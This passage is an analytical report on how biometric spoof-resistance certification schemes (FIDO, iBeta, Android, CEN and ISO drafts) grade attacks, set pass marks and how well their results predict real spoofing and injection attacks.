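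The same attack can look quite different under FIDO's rule and the European points. Suppose an evaluator rates the video as moderately hard to obtain and gives it the same ratings as the photograph on everything else. The video attack then scores 9 points and still has no rating under the CEN table, but FIDO places it in the harder of the two levels it tests. The custom mask belongs to Level C, which FIDO doesn't test, so a buyer would learn nothing about it from a FIDO result.

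FIDO's tests also leave out fingerprint moulds that the owner makes by pressing a finger into soft material. FIDO may add them if such attacks start to affect the products it certifies.

### iBeta's levels

iBeta, a US testing laboratory, sets a budget for each species instead of rating several factors. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) gives the limits for its first two levels. Its liveness-only test is an evaluation of the PAD subsystem.

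| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | layman | more knowledgeable, with access to specialised materials and equipment |
| Typical fakes | photographs, paper masks, short videos on a screen | silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Material cost per species | up to $30 | up to $300 |
| Species | 6 | 5 |
| Liveness-only test | 10 subjects, 900 presentations | 10 subjects, 750 presentations |
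| Full-system test | 6 subjects, 360 presentations | 6 subjects, 300 presentations |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |

A product must complete Level 1 before it can attempt Level 2. The liveness-only test at Level 2 has 750 presentations and a 1% limit, which allows seven successful attacks. If the limit applies to the total, all seven could come from one species, giving it an APCER of 4.7%. If it applies to each species, each is allowed only one success in 150 presentations. iBeta's table lists the limit beside the total number of presentations, which suggests that it applies to the total but doesn't confirm it.

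iBeta compares its Level 1 to FIDO's Level A and its Level 2 to Level B, but the match is loose. FIDO places paper masks and videos of the victim in Level B, whereas iBeta lists paper masks and short videos as typical of Level 1. Silicone masks are typical of iBeta's Level 2 but belong to FIDO's Level C. A product that passes iBeta Level 2 may therefore have faced more elaborate masks than one that passes FIDO's test, although it faced fewer species.

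iBeta added a third level in June 2025, initially for face recognition only, as Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reported. The first product to pass came from Yoti, a digital identity company, in January 2026. At the time, an iBeta director said that several other companies were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

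Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* lists time limits of eight hours at Level 1, two to four days at Level 2, and up to seven days to prepare each species at Level 3. It is a company blog post, so it is weaker evidence than iBeta's own documents. Unidata says that Level 3 has no fixed cost cap and that iBeta works out suitable tools and materials with the vendor. The post still gives caps of $30 for Level 1 and $300 for Level 2, which suggests that iBeta had not changed them when it introduced Level 3.

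If Unidata is right about Level 3, the vendor has some influence over how well equipped its attackers are. That would be a change, because iBeta states in its 2022 document that clients cannot choose the attacks.

iBeta set the levels and pass marks itself, so it can report that a test conformed to ISO/IEC 30107-3 but not that ISO has certified the product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which oversees the accreditation of US laboratories, forbids iBeta and its clients from claiming certification. Another laboratory can use the same level names for a different test. In August 2025, the face recognition company BioID (2025) announced an APCER of zero in a Level 3 test by the testing organisation TÜV. TÜV's testers may not have had the same time, materials or skill as iBeta's.

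BixeLab, another testing laboratory, has warned that people often compare or summarise Level 3 results without the test conditions, including the fakes used, the test method and the rules for accepting a transaction (Biometric Update, *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking*, February 2026).

### How easily a grade changes

A grade can look more precise than the judgements behind it. Small changes to the mask example move it across four grades:

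| Change to the mask example | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | Moderate/Substantial |
| The mask requires a 3D scan with the victim's full cooperation | 41 | High |
| The equipment becomes standard | 27 | Enhanced Basic |
| A published recipe cuts identification to under 3 days of skilled work | 26 | Enhanced Basic |
| The equipment becomes standard, a recipe is available, and each new mask takes under a day | 17 | Basic |

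The first change is only in how the evaluator describes the attack. Access to the victim's face is rated moderate if photographs from several angles are good enough, but an evaluator who believes that only a full scan will work must rate it difficult. BEAT's *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to indirect attacks* also lets evaluators choose which attacks to rate and how to allow for other protections, such as guards.

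Comments from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), printed in the CEN draft, show how unclear the categories can be. BSI points out that an attacker can get a sophisticated mask from a public service without owning expensive equipment. It also asks whether a headset costing about $3,500 counts as easy to buy. BSI adds that time and expertise are linked, so an evaluator who scores both may count some of the same difficulty twice. Worked examples can reduce such disagreements. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid provide some for biometric devices in a supporting document for Common Criteria.

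Evaluators need to agree on the boundaries between grades as well as on the points. CEN's draft on attacks that bypass the camera contains two sets of boundaries because the committee's edits are still visible. In one set, Moderate runs from 31 to 40 points, and in the other, anything from 26 points up is High, so the mask's 33 points would make it Moderate under the first and High under the second.

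Attacks get lower grades over time as tools become cheaper. In August 2023 FIDO added deepfakes, videos in which software animates a person's face, to Levels A and B. A deepfake made from one photograph with a cheap, readily available tool is now a Level A attack. FIDO's description of Level C still includes animating a single photograph with sophisticated computer vision, so two attacks that start from the same photograph can be graded differently depending on the tools used.

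FIDO assigns each spoof recipe to a level and has to move it when it becomes easier, which FIDO expects to do in future updates. iBeta instead caps the cost of materials, so testers can use a better mask at Level 2 once its materials cost less than $300, without any change to the rules. A Level 2 pass from 2022 may so reflect weaker fakes than one from 2026, even if the budget and error rate are the same in both reports.

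Demand for harder tests may also be rising. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* reported in June 2026 that Evan Call, iBeta's director of biometrics sales and marketing, said many people seem to see Level 3 as "the new Level 2". Call has a commercial interest in the higher level, so his remark is only weak evidence that buyers' expectations have changed.

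Publication can make an attack easier much more suddenly. Of the mask's original 33 points, 17 are for identification, and an attacker with full instructions can avoid most of that work. The other 16 points better reflect the effort of copying the attack, but the European grade uses the sum of both phases. A single total can therefore make an attack seem too difficult for people who already have the instructions. This problem would be worse for prompt injection tiers, since copying a piece of text takes almost no effort.

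After the recipe for an attack is published, evaluators can rescore identification to account for it, as in the fourth row of the table. FIDO has no separate identification score, so it must reconsider the level of the whole attack. In both systems, a product can lose its claim to resist a certain kind of attacker even if the product and the rate at which it accepts the fake stay the same.

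## What must a biometric product score to be certified?

An attack's grade determines which tests include it, but whether a product passes depends on how often the attack works. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so certifiers choose their own. At FIDO's stricter levels, a product may accept at most 7% of the attacks from each species, or kind of fake. Android also uses 7% for its strongest class of biometric, but applies it to the average over all species, so one species may succeed far more often.

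### Who does what in a FIDO certification

Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), the vendor applies to FIDO and signs a contract with an accredited laboratory. The vendor then gives the laboratory the product and a test harness, software that lets testers enrol people and log each decision. The laboratory writes a test plan, which FIDO's secretariat, the staff experts who oversee certification, must approve before testing starts. Afterwards the laboratory reports to the vendor and the secretariat, and the secretariat decides whether the product passes.

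The vendor chooses the laboratory, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. The secretariat limits this by approving each laboratory's choice of attack species and checking that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes.

The certificate lists the product, its version, the test environment, the level achieved and the IAPAR limit for that level. It tells a buyer, for example, that no species exceeded 7%, but not which species came closest. The laboratory's report contains that information, but only the vendor may share the report with outsiders.

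A vendor that changes a certified product may have to return to the laboratory. A new sensor requires a new certification. If only the matching software changes, the laboratory can retest a device component with the biometric data it collected the first time, as long as the vendor has never received that data. Certificates for remote face verification also expire after three years. FIDO can suspend a certificate if it learns of a problem. It then removes the product from its public list but doesn't announce the suspension.

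### How the laboratory runs the attacks

FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1, from January 2025, as the active version of the requirements. The vendor chooses the product's threshold and can't change it during the test. Fifteen people enrol, and the laboratory selects six Level A and eight Level B species to use against them. The laboratory must tailor four of the Level B species to the product's technology. For example, it might add graphite to a fake finger if the fingerprint sensor measures electrical conductivity.

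The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each person, or 14 × 15 = 210 fakes. It checks their quality before using them, for instance by confirming that a similar system without PAD accepts them. Otherwise, a badly made mask would lower the IAPAR for reasons unrelated to the product.

Testers present each fake in ten transactions. A transaction is one or more attempts that end in a decision to accept or reject, normally within 30 seconds. The vendor defines how many attempts a transaction may contain. Each species therefore gets 150 transactions, and the whole test has 2,100. If the sensor captures nothing from a fake, the transaction counts as a failed attack. If the sensor doesn't react at all to at least three fakes made from one material, the laboratory may skip the rest and record an IAPAR of 0% for that material.

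The FIDO Alliance also requires the laboratory to send the vendor its recipes and materials for the fakes well before testing. This helps the vendor prepare, but it also lets the vendor tune the product to stop those fakes. A good result may therefore be weaker evidence that the product stops fakes the vendor hasn't seen.

### FIDO's pass marks

FIDO certifies components for devices such as phones at four levels. These describe how well the product performs, whereas Levels A, B and C describe how difficult an attack is.

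| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| FAR limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| FRR limit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| IAPAR limit for each species | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Acceptances allowed in 150 transactions | 22 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

The number in a level's name indicates resistance to spoofs, and the plus sign indicates a larger and stricter accuracy test. All four levels use the same 14 species.

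One clause of the requirements conflicts with this table by applying the 0.01% FAR limit to Levels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. The table is almost certainly right. A test with 25 people has only 300 pairs of different people, and even if the product accepts none of them, FIDO's formula gives an upper bound of 0.54% for the FAR. That shows compliance with a 1% limit but not with a 0.01% limit. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* also supports the table, reporting that a Level 2 fingerprint product faced a FAR limit of 1%. The product's IAPAR was below 1% over 2,100 transactions.

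At Levels 1 and 2, the vendor must also claim a FAR of 0.01% or lower and support the claim with its own test data. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows FIDO's rules and that the laboratory's own smaller test doesn't contradict the claim.

FIDO has a separate programme for remote face verification, in which a person proves their identity online by taking a selfie that software compares with the photograph on an identity document. These products must meet two limits for spoofs. They may accept no more than 7% of any species, and less than 4% of all attacks together. (A note in the requirements allows 84 acceptances in 2,100 transactions, which is exactly 4%, so the two versions of the overall limit differ by one acceptance.)

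The overall limit keeps a product that is mediocre against every species from being certified. A product that accepted ten attacks of each species would stay within every species limit, but its 140 acceptances would give it an overall rate of 6.7%, which is above the overall limit.

The remote face test doesn't include attacks that bypass the camera, although an attacker working from home can attempt them. FIDO requires the vendor to document its defences against these attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents but doesn't attack the product.

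Vendors also help write the rules. iProov staff were among the editors of version 4.1 of the requirements, and Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* named iProov as the first vendor to obtain the remote face certificate. Vendors have useful expertise, but they also benefit from limits that their products can meet.

The revision history shows how much the limits depend on judgement. FIDO's January 2018 draft set a limit of 20% for most species and 50% for the rest. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then added the 15% option in 2021. That year it also reduced the number of people in the spoof test from 25 to 15 and increased the number of Level B species from six to eight.

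### What 150 transactions can show

At Level 2, a product passes with 10 acceptances in 150 transactions (6.7%) and fails with 11 (7.3%). A difference of one acceptance can easily be due to chance. The next table shows how often a product would pass if its true acceptance rate were the same for every species and the outcome of each transaction were independent of the others.

| True rate | Chance that one species passes | Chance that all 14 pass |
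|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 7% | 52% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11% | almost zero |

A product with a true rate of 5% for every species would usually fail, because its measured rate would have to stay within the limit for all 14 species. For this reason, the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit. The test is less reliable at catching a single weakness. A product that accepts 10% of attacks from one species and almost none from the others would pass about one time in nine.

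A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If a species has no acceptances in 150 independent transactions, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 2%, since (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ is about 5%. With ten acceptances, the upper bound is about 11%, above the 7% limit.

FIDO allows for uncertainty in FAR but not in IAPAR. A product meets the FAR limit only if the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval is below the limit, so the measured rate has to be lower still. In FIDO's simulation of a test with 298,900 comparisons, a product could have only 23 false accepts, although a FAR of 0.01% would correspond to about 30. For IAPAR, only the measured rate has to stay within the limit. Applying the 80% rule to spoofs would reduce the permitted acceptances at Level 2 from ten to seven, even if all the transactions were independent.

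The 150 transactions aren't independent, because they involve only 15 people, with one fake of each. If the first presentation of a volunteer's photograph fools the phone, perhaps because the phone handles that person's face badly, the next nine are more likely to succeed. In an extreme case, a phone might accept one volunteer's photograph all ten times and always reject the other 14. It would pass at Level 2 with ten acceptances in 150, although anyone with a photograph of that volunteer could always get in.

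Statisticians account for such clustering by calculating how many independent transactions would provide the same amount of information:

effective transactions = 150 ÷ (1 + 9r)

Here r is the correlation between two transactions that use the same person's fake. It is 0 if one outcome says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always agree. The 9 is the number of further transactions with each fake after the first. For a species with no acceptances, the upper bound depends heavily on r:

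| r | Effective transactions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

A laboratory can't estimate r from a test with no acceptances, because every person has the same result. Combining the 14 species into one sample of 2,100 doesn't solve the problem, because the same 15 people supply the faces or fingers for all of them.

For FAR and FRR, FIDO requires bootstrapping, a method that accounts for clustering. Software randomly draws a new group of the same size from the volunteers, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times. If the error rate depends heavily on a few unusual people, it varies more between groups, which widens the confidence interval. FIDO doesn't require bootstrapping for IAPAR, and 15 people would give only a rough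 interval anyway.

### How Android finds the strongest attack

Android's procedure has two phases, calibration and test. In the calibration phase, testers look for the most effective way to present each species. For faces, the Android Open Source Project tells them to vary the fake, the lighting, the phone's orientation and the person whose face they copy. They then move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees and record every position that unlocks it. The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position, which testers use throughout the test phase.

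Calibration can greatly change the result. Suppose a photograph unlocks a phone in 1 of 50 attempts when a tester holds it directly in front of the camera, but in 6 of 50 when the tester tilts it. The measured rate might be 2% without calibration but would be 12% with it. A real attacker can also try different angles, so 12% is the better guide to the risk.

In the test phase, testers enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts to unlock the phone with each person's fake. The spoof acceptance rate is:

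SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₑ) ÷ (U × E) × 100%

E is the number of enrolments, U is the number of attempts per enrolment, and each S is the number of successful attempts for one enrolment. If ten fakes get ten attempts each and unlock the phone six times in total, the SAR is 6 ÷ 100, or 6%.

The Android Open Source Project recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate from 2% to 12%. Its table gives 385 attempts per person for this margin, which would take about 32 hours with ten people. But 385 is the textbook number for a rate near 50%, and about 100 independent attempts are enough for a rate near 7%. The minimum test also has 100 attempts, but it makes ten on each of ten people. These provide less information than 100 independent attempts, so the real margin is wider than five points.

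Android also excludes failed captures from its rate, while FIDO includes them. Suppose testers present a fake 150 times, the sensor captures too little to attempt a match 50 times, and the phone unlocks nine times. The rate is 6% under FIDO's method (9 of 150) and 9% under Android's (9 of 100), so the phone would meet a 7% limit only under FIDO's method.

### Android's three classes

The Android Open Source Project sets the binding limits in the compatibility requirements for Android phones. A biometric must also process its data securely to reach Class 2 or 3.

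| | Class 3 (formerly Strong) | Class 2 (formerly Weak) | Class 1 (formerly Convenience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species together | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level A species | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B species | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single species | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recommended limit for a single species | 7% | 20% | 30% |

The limits for Levels A and B appear to apply to all the species in a level combined, since a separate limit applies to each species. A Class 3 phone can therefore be very weak against one species. Suppose testers make 100 attempts with each of FIDO's 14 species, and the phone accepts 40 attempts with one Level B species and none with the other 13.

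| | Result | Class 3 limit |
|---|---|---|
| All species | 40 of 1,400, or 2.9% | 7% |
| Level B species | 40 of 800, or 5% | 20% |
| Worst species | 40 of 100, or 40% | 40% |

The phone meets all three limits. It would still meet them if a second Level B species also succeeded 40% of the time, because the overall rate would be only 5.7%. In either case, the phone would fail at every level under FIDO's rules, and ISO/IEC's worst-species figure would be 40%. Google strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that Class 3 phones stay within 7% for each species, which would bring Android close to FIDO's rule.

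### Attempt limits, PINs and permissions

An acceptance rate describes one attempt or transaction, but an attacker with a stolen phone can keep trying until it locks. FIDO recommends that laboratories switch off attempt limits during the test, because it would be very hard to complete 150 transactions for each species on a product that locked after five failures. The measured rate therefore doesn't include the protection these limits provide in normal use.

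FIDO requires products to limit attempts outside the test. Remote face verification must allow no more than five transactions. A phone might also allow five before requiring a PIN or password.

Android phones must ask for a PIN, pattern or password after at most 20 failed biometric attempts. With a Class 1 or 2 biometric, the owner must enter the PIN or use a Class 3 biometric after three failures or four hours without use. The owner must also enter the PIN at least once every 24 hours, compared with every 72 hours for Class 3.

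As a result, a Class 3 phone can give an attacker many more attempts than a Class 2 phone. If attempts were independent and both phones were at their limits, a fake with a 20% acceptance rate would get into the Class 2 phone within three attempts 49% of the time, and a fake with a 7% rate would get into the Class 3 phone within 20 attempts 77% of the time. Repeated attempts with the same fake aren't independent, so the real difference is probably smaller, and a phone maker can set a limit lower than 20. Even so, an acceptance rate is a poor guide to a phone's security unless it is reported with the number of attempts the phone allows.

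An attacker who has watched the owner enter the PIN can unlock the phone without a fake. A spoof test measures only one way into the phone, so a good result can't make the phone safer than its PIN.

Android also limits what a successful spoof can achieve. A Class 1 biometric can unlock the phone, but apps can't use it. Apps can use a Class 2 biometric to check who is present, but only a Class 3 biometric can release the cryptographic keys that an app may use to protect payments or logins. If a biometric's acceptance rate exceeds 7%, the phone must warn the owner that the biometric may be less secure than a strong PIN.

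FIDO's metadata service similarly lets online services, such as banks, look up the certified spoof resistance of a customer's device. Depending on the result, a bank might let the customer check a balance but not transfer money. A higher acceptance rate may be tolerable if a successful attacker can do little harm.

### The dispute over calling 7% strong

When Google introduced the 7% line in 2018, Mohan explained that most fingerprint systems had a spoof and imposter acceptance rate of about 7%, which made it a reasonable starting point for other biometrics. He added that Google could lower the limit as the technology improved. Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* reported another reason, that a single dividing line gave Android a scalable way to sort biometrics into tiers. (Despite the headline, the 7% limit applied to spoofs and imposters,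 not to FAR.)

Some biometrics companies consider the limit far too generous. *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, a Biometric Update article that draws on one in Computerworld, quotes Frances Zelazny of Anonybit, who called 7% "very very high". It also quotes Jay Meier of FaceTec, who called the specification "laughably bad" and warned that it could enable identity theft, because many people use their phone's biometrics to protect passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the article, a strong biometric should have an error rate closer to 1%. Both companies sell biometric products, so they benefit if businesses lose confidence in the biometrics built into phones.

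Some independent evidence supports a lower limit. The Elan fingerprint product had an IAPAR below 1% in FIDO's test, and iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) gives a limit of 1% for its Level 2 test. These figures show that products can score well below 7% in some tests, but the same products might not score 1% on Android's test. Android's testers search for the best position before they start counting, which should produce higher rates than presenting the same fake without that search.

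Google responded that phone makers choose which class to build, and that it strongly recommends telling users the class and its risks. This doesn't answer the objection, because phones that accept 7% and 0.5% of attacks can both be Class 3, so an owner who knows only the class can't tell which of the two rates applies.

The critics are right that "strong" covers too wide a range, but lowering the overall 7% limit would solve only part of the problem. Even with an overall limit of 3%, the phone in the earlier example would still pass, although one kind of fake unlocks it 40% of the time. Making the recommended 7% limit for each kind of fake compulsory would prevent this.

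## How well have spoof test results predicted real attacks?

The best evidence would compare certified products' scores with the number of spoofs that criminals later get past them. Few such figures exist, partly because a company may never notice a successful spoof. The available evidence comes from government tests, research competitions and consumer organisations. It suggests four reasons why a product with a good score may fail against a real attacker: another person gets better results with the same fake, the attacker uses a kind of fake that the laboratory didn't test, the product changes, or the attacker bypasses the sensor.

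### Phones that a printed photograph can unlock

Which?, a UK consumer organisation, tests face unlock by showing phones a printed photograph of their owner. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that this fooled 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. An earlier test by Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer organisation, and its partners unlocked 42 of 110 phones the same way, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition doesn’t work as intended on 42 of 110 tested smartphones*.

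The attack takes very little effort. In Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* (2023), testers used an office printer, ordinary paper and photographs that weren't especially high-resolution.

The 64% is a share of phone models, so it isn't an attack acceptance rate. It also isn't the share of all phones on sale that a photograph can unlock, because Which? chose the models it tested.

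Few of the phones that failed seem to have had a good test score, so most of these failures don't contradict one. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock is Class 1, Android's weakest class, and Nokia had said the same of its affected phones in 2023. Motorola said its phones require a code after four idle hours, which matches Android's rule for Classes 1 and 2. Which? doesn't mention a FIDO or iBeta certificate for any phone that failed. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10, which Speight describes as Class 3, are among the phones that resisted the photograph. In this small comparison, Android's classes predicted the results correctly, but only for one of the easiest attacks.

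Some of the phones may not even qualify for Class 1, which requires that no single species succeed more than 40% of the time. Which? said in 2023 that it could fool the affected phones "easily and repeatedly", but it did not give a success rate for each phone, so it's unclear whether any exceeded the limit.

Which? also compared its results with a European standard under which, it said, 2D face recognition must not be "duped" more than once in 50,000 times. That equals Android's 0.002% limit for FAR, so the figure probably concerns strangers showing their own faces. If so, Which? compared its photo results with a limit that doesn't apply to photos.

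### When another tester gets a different result

Which? unlocked two Nokia models with a photograph, but Nokia told Which? that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem. Both accounts may be accurate, because lighting, print quality and the angle of the photograph can affect the result. Neither gave enough detail to show what caused the difference.

A buyer who relied on Nokia's result would have underestimated the risk, even though the phone, the owner and the general kind of fake were the same. ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns about this variation between testers.

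Researchers can remove this variation by running every algorithm on the same stored images. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the adjustments a real attacker could make after a failed attempt, such as tilting a photograph or improving a mould. Stored images are therefore better for ranking algorithms than for estimating how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

### Fakes that the laboratory didn't test

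In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used stored images to compare 82 face PAD algorithms from 45 developers. The test included about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*).

The attacks belonged to nine types, all publicly documented. NIST planned to keep its selection secret so that developers couldn't tune their algorithms to those types. Afterwards, NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well. FIDO's laboratories, by contrast, send the vendor their recipes before testing.

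The table gives the best results for impersonation attacks in still images. Different algorithms achieved them, so no single product had all these scores.

| Attack | Attack images | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
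| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

No algorithm did well against every type of attack. Even the best one against type 4 attacks missed 13% of them at that setting. To catch 99% of them, a company would have had to flag one genuine image in five, even with the best algorithm for that purpose.

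An algorithm could have earned a nearly perfect score on a test that included only photographs and silicone masks, but that score wouldn't have shown how well it detected type 4. The results also show that how hard a fake is to make doesn't determine how well PAD detects it. FIDO places silicone masks in its hardest level, yet the best algorithm caught all of them.

Every algorithm made more errors when a familiar attack was changed slightly so that the edges of the photograph or tablet and the subject's hands were out of view. Many had probably been using those edges and hands as clues.

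Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reported that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most spoofs. That is fair for the attacks in the test, since even software that misses 13% catches 87%. It is less reassuring if attackers learn which type of spoof works and use only that one.

Ngan and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that different algorithms miss different fakes.

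The algorithms NIST tested worked only from ordinary images and videos, without depth sensors or instructions to the user, so the 13% is a poor guide to phones that map the face in three dimensions. NIST's list of face evaluation reports, which runs to August 2025, includes no later evaluation of spoof detection.

The best evidence about new fingerprint fakes comes from LivDet, a competition that began in 2009. Its organisers have made it increasingly hard for entrants to prepare for particular fakes. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) introduced a new way of making fakes that strongly affected the results. The organisers supplied only genuine fingerprints for training in *LivDet2023* (2023), and no training data in 2025.

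In the newest round, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, compared two ways of making fingerprint fakes. For ordinary fakes, the owner helps to make the mould. For ScreenSpoof fakes, the maker works from a photograph of a print left on a phone screen, which is closer to what a thief could obtain. The entry from JIIOV Technology had the best overall accuracy in the test that combined PAD with fingerprint matching:

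| JIIOV's entry | Dermalog sensor | GreenBit sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fakes missed by the PAD | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| ScreenSpoof fakes missed by the PAD | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary fakes accepted by the full system | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| ScreenSpoof fakes accepted by the full system | 25.9% | 30.5% |

The PAD flagged no more than 2% of real fingers in any of these tests, so a change in threshold doesn't explain the difference. The full system's average acceptance rate would have been below FIDO's 7% limit with ordinary fakes alone, but it was about four times that limit with ScreenSpoof fakes.

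The new fakes were harder to detect even when they were made of the same material as the ordinary ones. In a subset of the latex fakes presented to the GreenBit sensor, JIIOV's PAD missed 8% of the ordinary ones and 58% of the ScreenSpoof ones. A laboratory that reported only "latex" would have hidden the more important variable, which was how the maker obtained the print. JIIOV had trained its entry on data from earlier LivDet rounds, so ScreenSpoof may not have been completely new to it. A completely unfamiliar fake might evade detection even more often.

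Only three entries competed on these sensors, which is too few to represent the products on sale. One of the others, from UNIFESP, missed fewer ScreenSpoof fakes, but its full system rejected the rightful user in 99.7% of comparisons.

### When the product changes

*LivDet2025* also shows what can happen when PAD software moves to a different device. Dermalog entered a program that checks phone photographs of fingers. Its training data included the iPhone 7, iPhone X and Galaxy S7, but not the Huawei P20 Pro.

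| Phone | Real fingers flagged as fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| iPhone X | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Galaxy S7 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 93.5% | 0.1% |

The program was almost useless on the Huawei phone because it classified nearly everything as fake, which is also why it missed the fewest fakes there. A manufacturer would have to change the threshold or retrain the program before selling such a phone. The program might then miss more fakes, and the earlier results couldn't show how many. This supports FIDO's rule that a product with a new sensor needs a new certification.

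A change from one product generation to the next can also improve security. According to Speight, a photograph unlocked Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones but not the S26 series. A test result for either series would have misled a buyer who assumed it applied to the other.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer to take a video selfie on their own phone or laptop. An attacker who controls that device can replace the camera's video with different footage before the bank's software analyses it. This is called a biometric injection attack. The replacement might be a deepfake or a genuine recording of the victim.

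A product that rejects every photograph and mask in a laboratory may still accept the injected video. A depth sensor can't help if the software never receives its measurements, and a genuine recording shows a real face, so there are no paper edges or silicone skin to detect. This is the hardest of the four causes of failure for a conventional spoof test to reveal, because testing more fakes at the camera doesn't show whether an attacker can replace the camera's output.

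ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes these attacks because its series covers only what someone presents to the sensor. The first part of the series identifies nine points at which an attacker could interfere with a biometric system, including presentation at the sensor and replacement of the data after capture. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a separate standard, covers attacks that replace the data after capture.

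Injection testing also requires different skills, because someone who makes good masks may not know how to take control of a phone's software. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO therefore set up a joint working group from its biometrics and information security committees.

FIDO only asks vendors to document their defences against injection, probably because nobody had agreed on a test in time. The FIDO Alliance added its remote face programme to the requirements in April 2024, and CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) came out that November. In January 2025, FIDO's requirements still cited an unpublished CEN document for their definition of injection attack detection.

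CEN/TS 18099 covers the attacks that ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves out, but excludes presentation attack testing. A remote identity product therefore needs both kinds of test. The CEN specification also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, although these can be an important defence against someone altering the video in transit.

The ISO/IEC draft builds on CEN's work. It divides an attack into the method of getting data into the system and the false sample itself, such as a deepfake. It groups the samples into species, as in spoof testing, grades attacks with the European point table, and sets these minimum requirements for its two higher levels:

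| | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|
| Species of false sample | 10 | 15 |
| Injection methods | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation time | 25 person-days | 30 person-days |
| Hardest attack the product must detect | Moderate/Substantial | High |

At the Basic level, developers can declare their own conformity or have an evaluation centre spend two or three days on the product.

Unlike ISO/IEC 30107-3, the draft has no attack acceptance rate. Its only formulas are for how often the product rejects genuine users. Two successes are enough for an attack to count as a vulnerability, as under the grade-based pass mark in CEN's draft on biometric products. This threshold is easier to justify for injection, because a stored video is identical each time, while the way a tester holds a mask varies.

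If the evaluators can't find a way to inject anything in the time allowed, they don't have to make any false samples, so a product could pass without being tested on a single deepfake. The result would show that its defences against injection had stopped one team for about five weeks, but not that its software could recognise a deepfake if a better team injected one.

In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described the European specification CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification in use for showing resistance to injection. ISO/IEC listed its standard as a working draft in June 2026. iBeta began offering tests under CEN/TS 18099 that month and expected the ISO/IEC standard in 2027, according to a sponsored article in Biometric Update.

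Reliable figures for injection attacks in the field are hard to find. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, but the forecast comes from a market report and buyers' guide that it produced with the research company Goode Intelligence, and it doesn't indicate how many attacks would succeed. A better reason for concern, from the same article, is that an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack at volume, while most presentation attacks need a person to hold up each fake.

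*LivDet2025* reports a test of a related attack. Orrù and colleagues digitally altered stored images of fake fingerprints to fool their own detector, then ran the altered images through the entrants' software. JIIOV's miss rate rose from 31% to 78% for one ScreenSpoof material but fell from 8% to 0% for ordinary latex. Most of UNIFESP's miss rates also fell. Digital access can make an attack much stronger, but an alteration that fools one detector may make a fake easier for another to catch.

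### What the schemes have achieved

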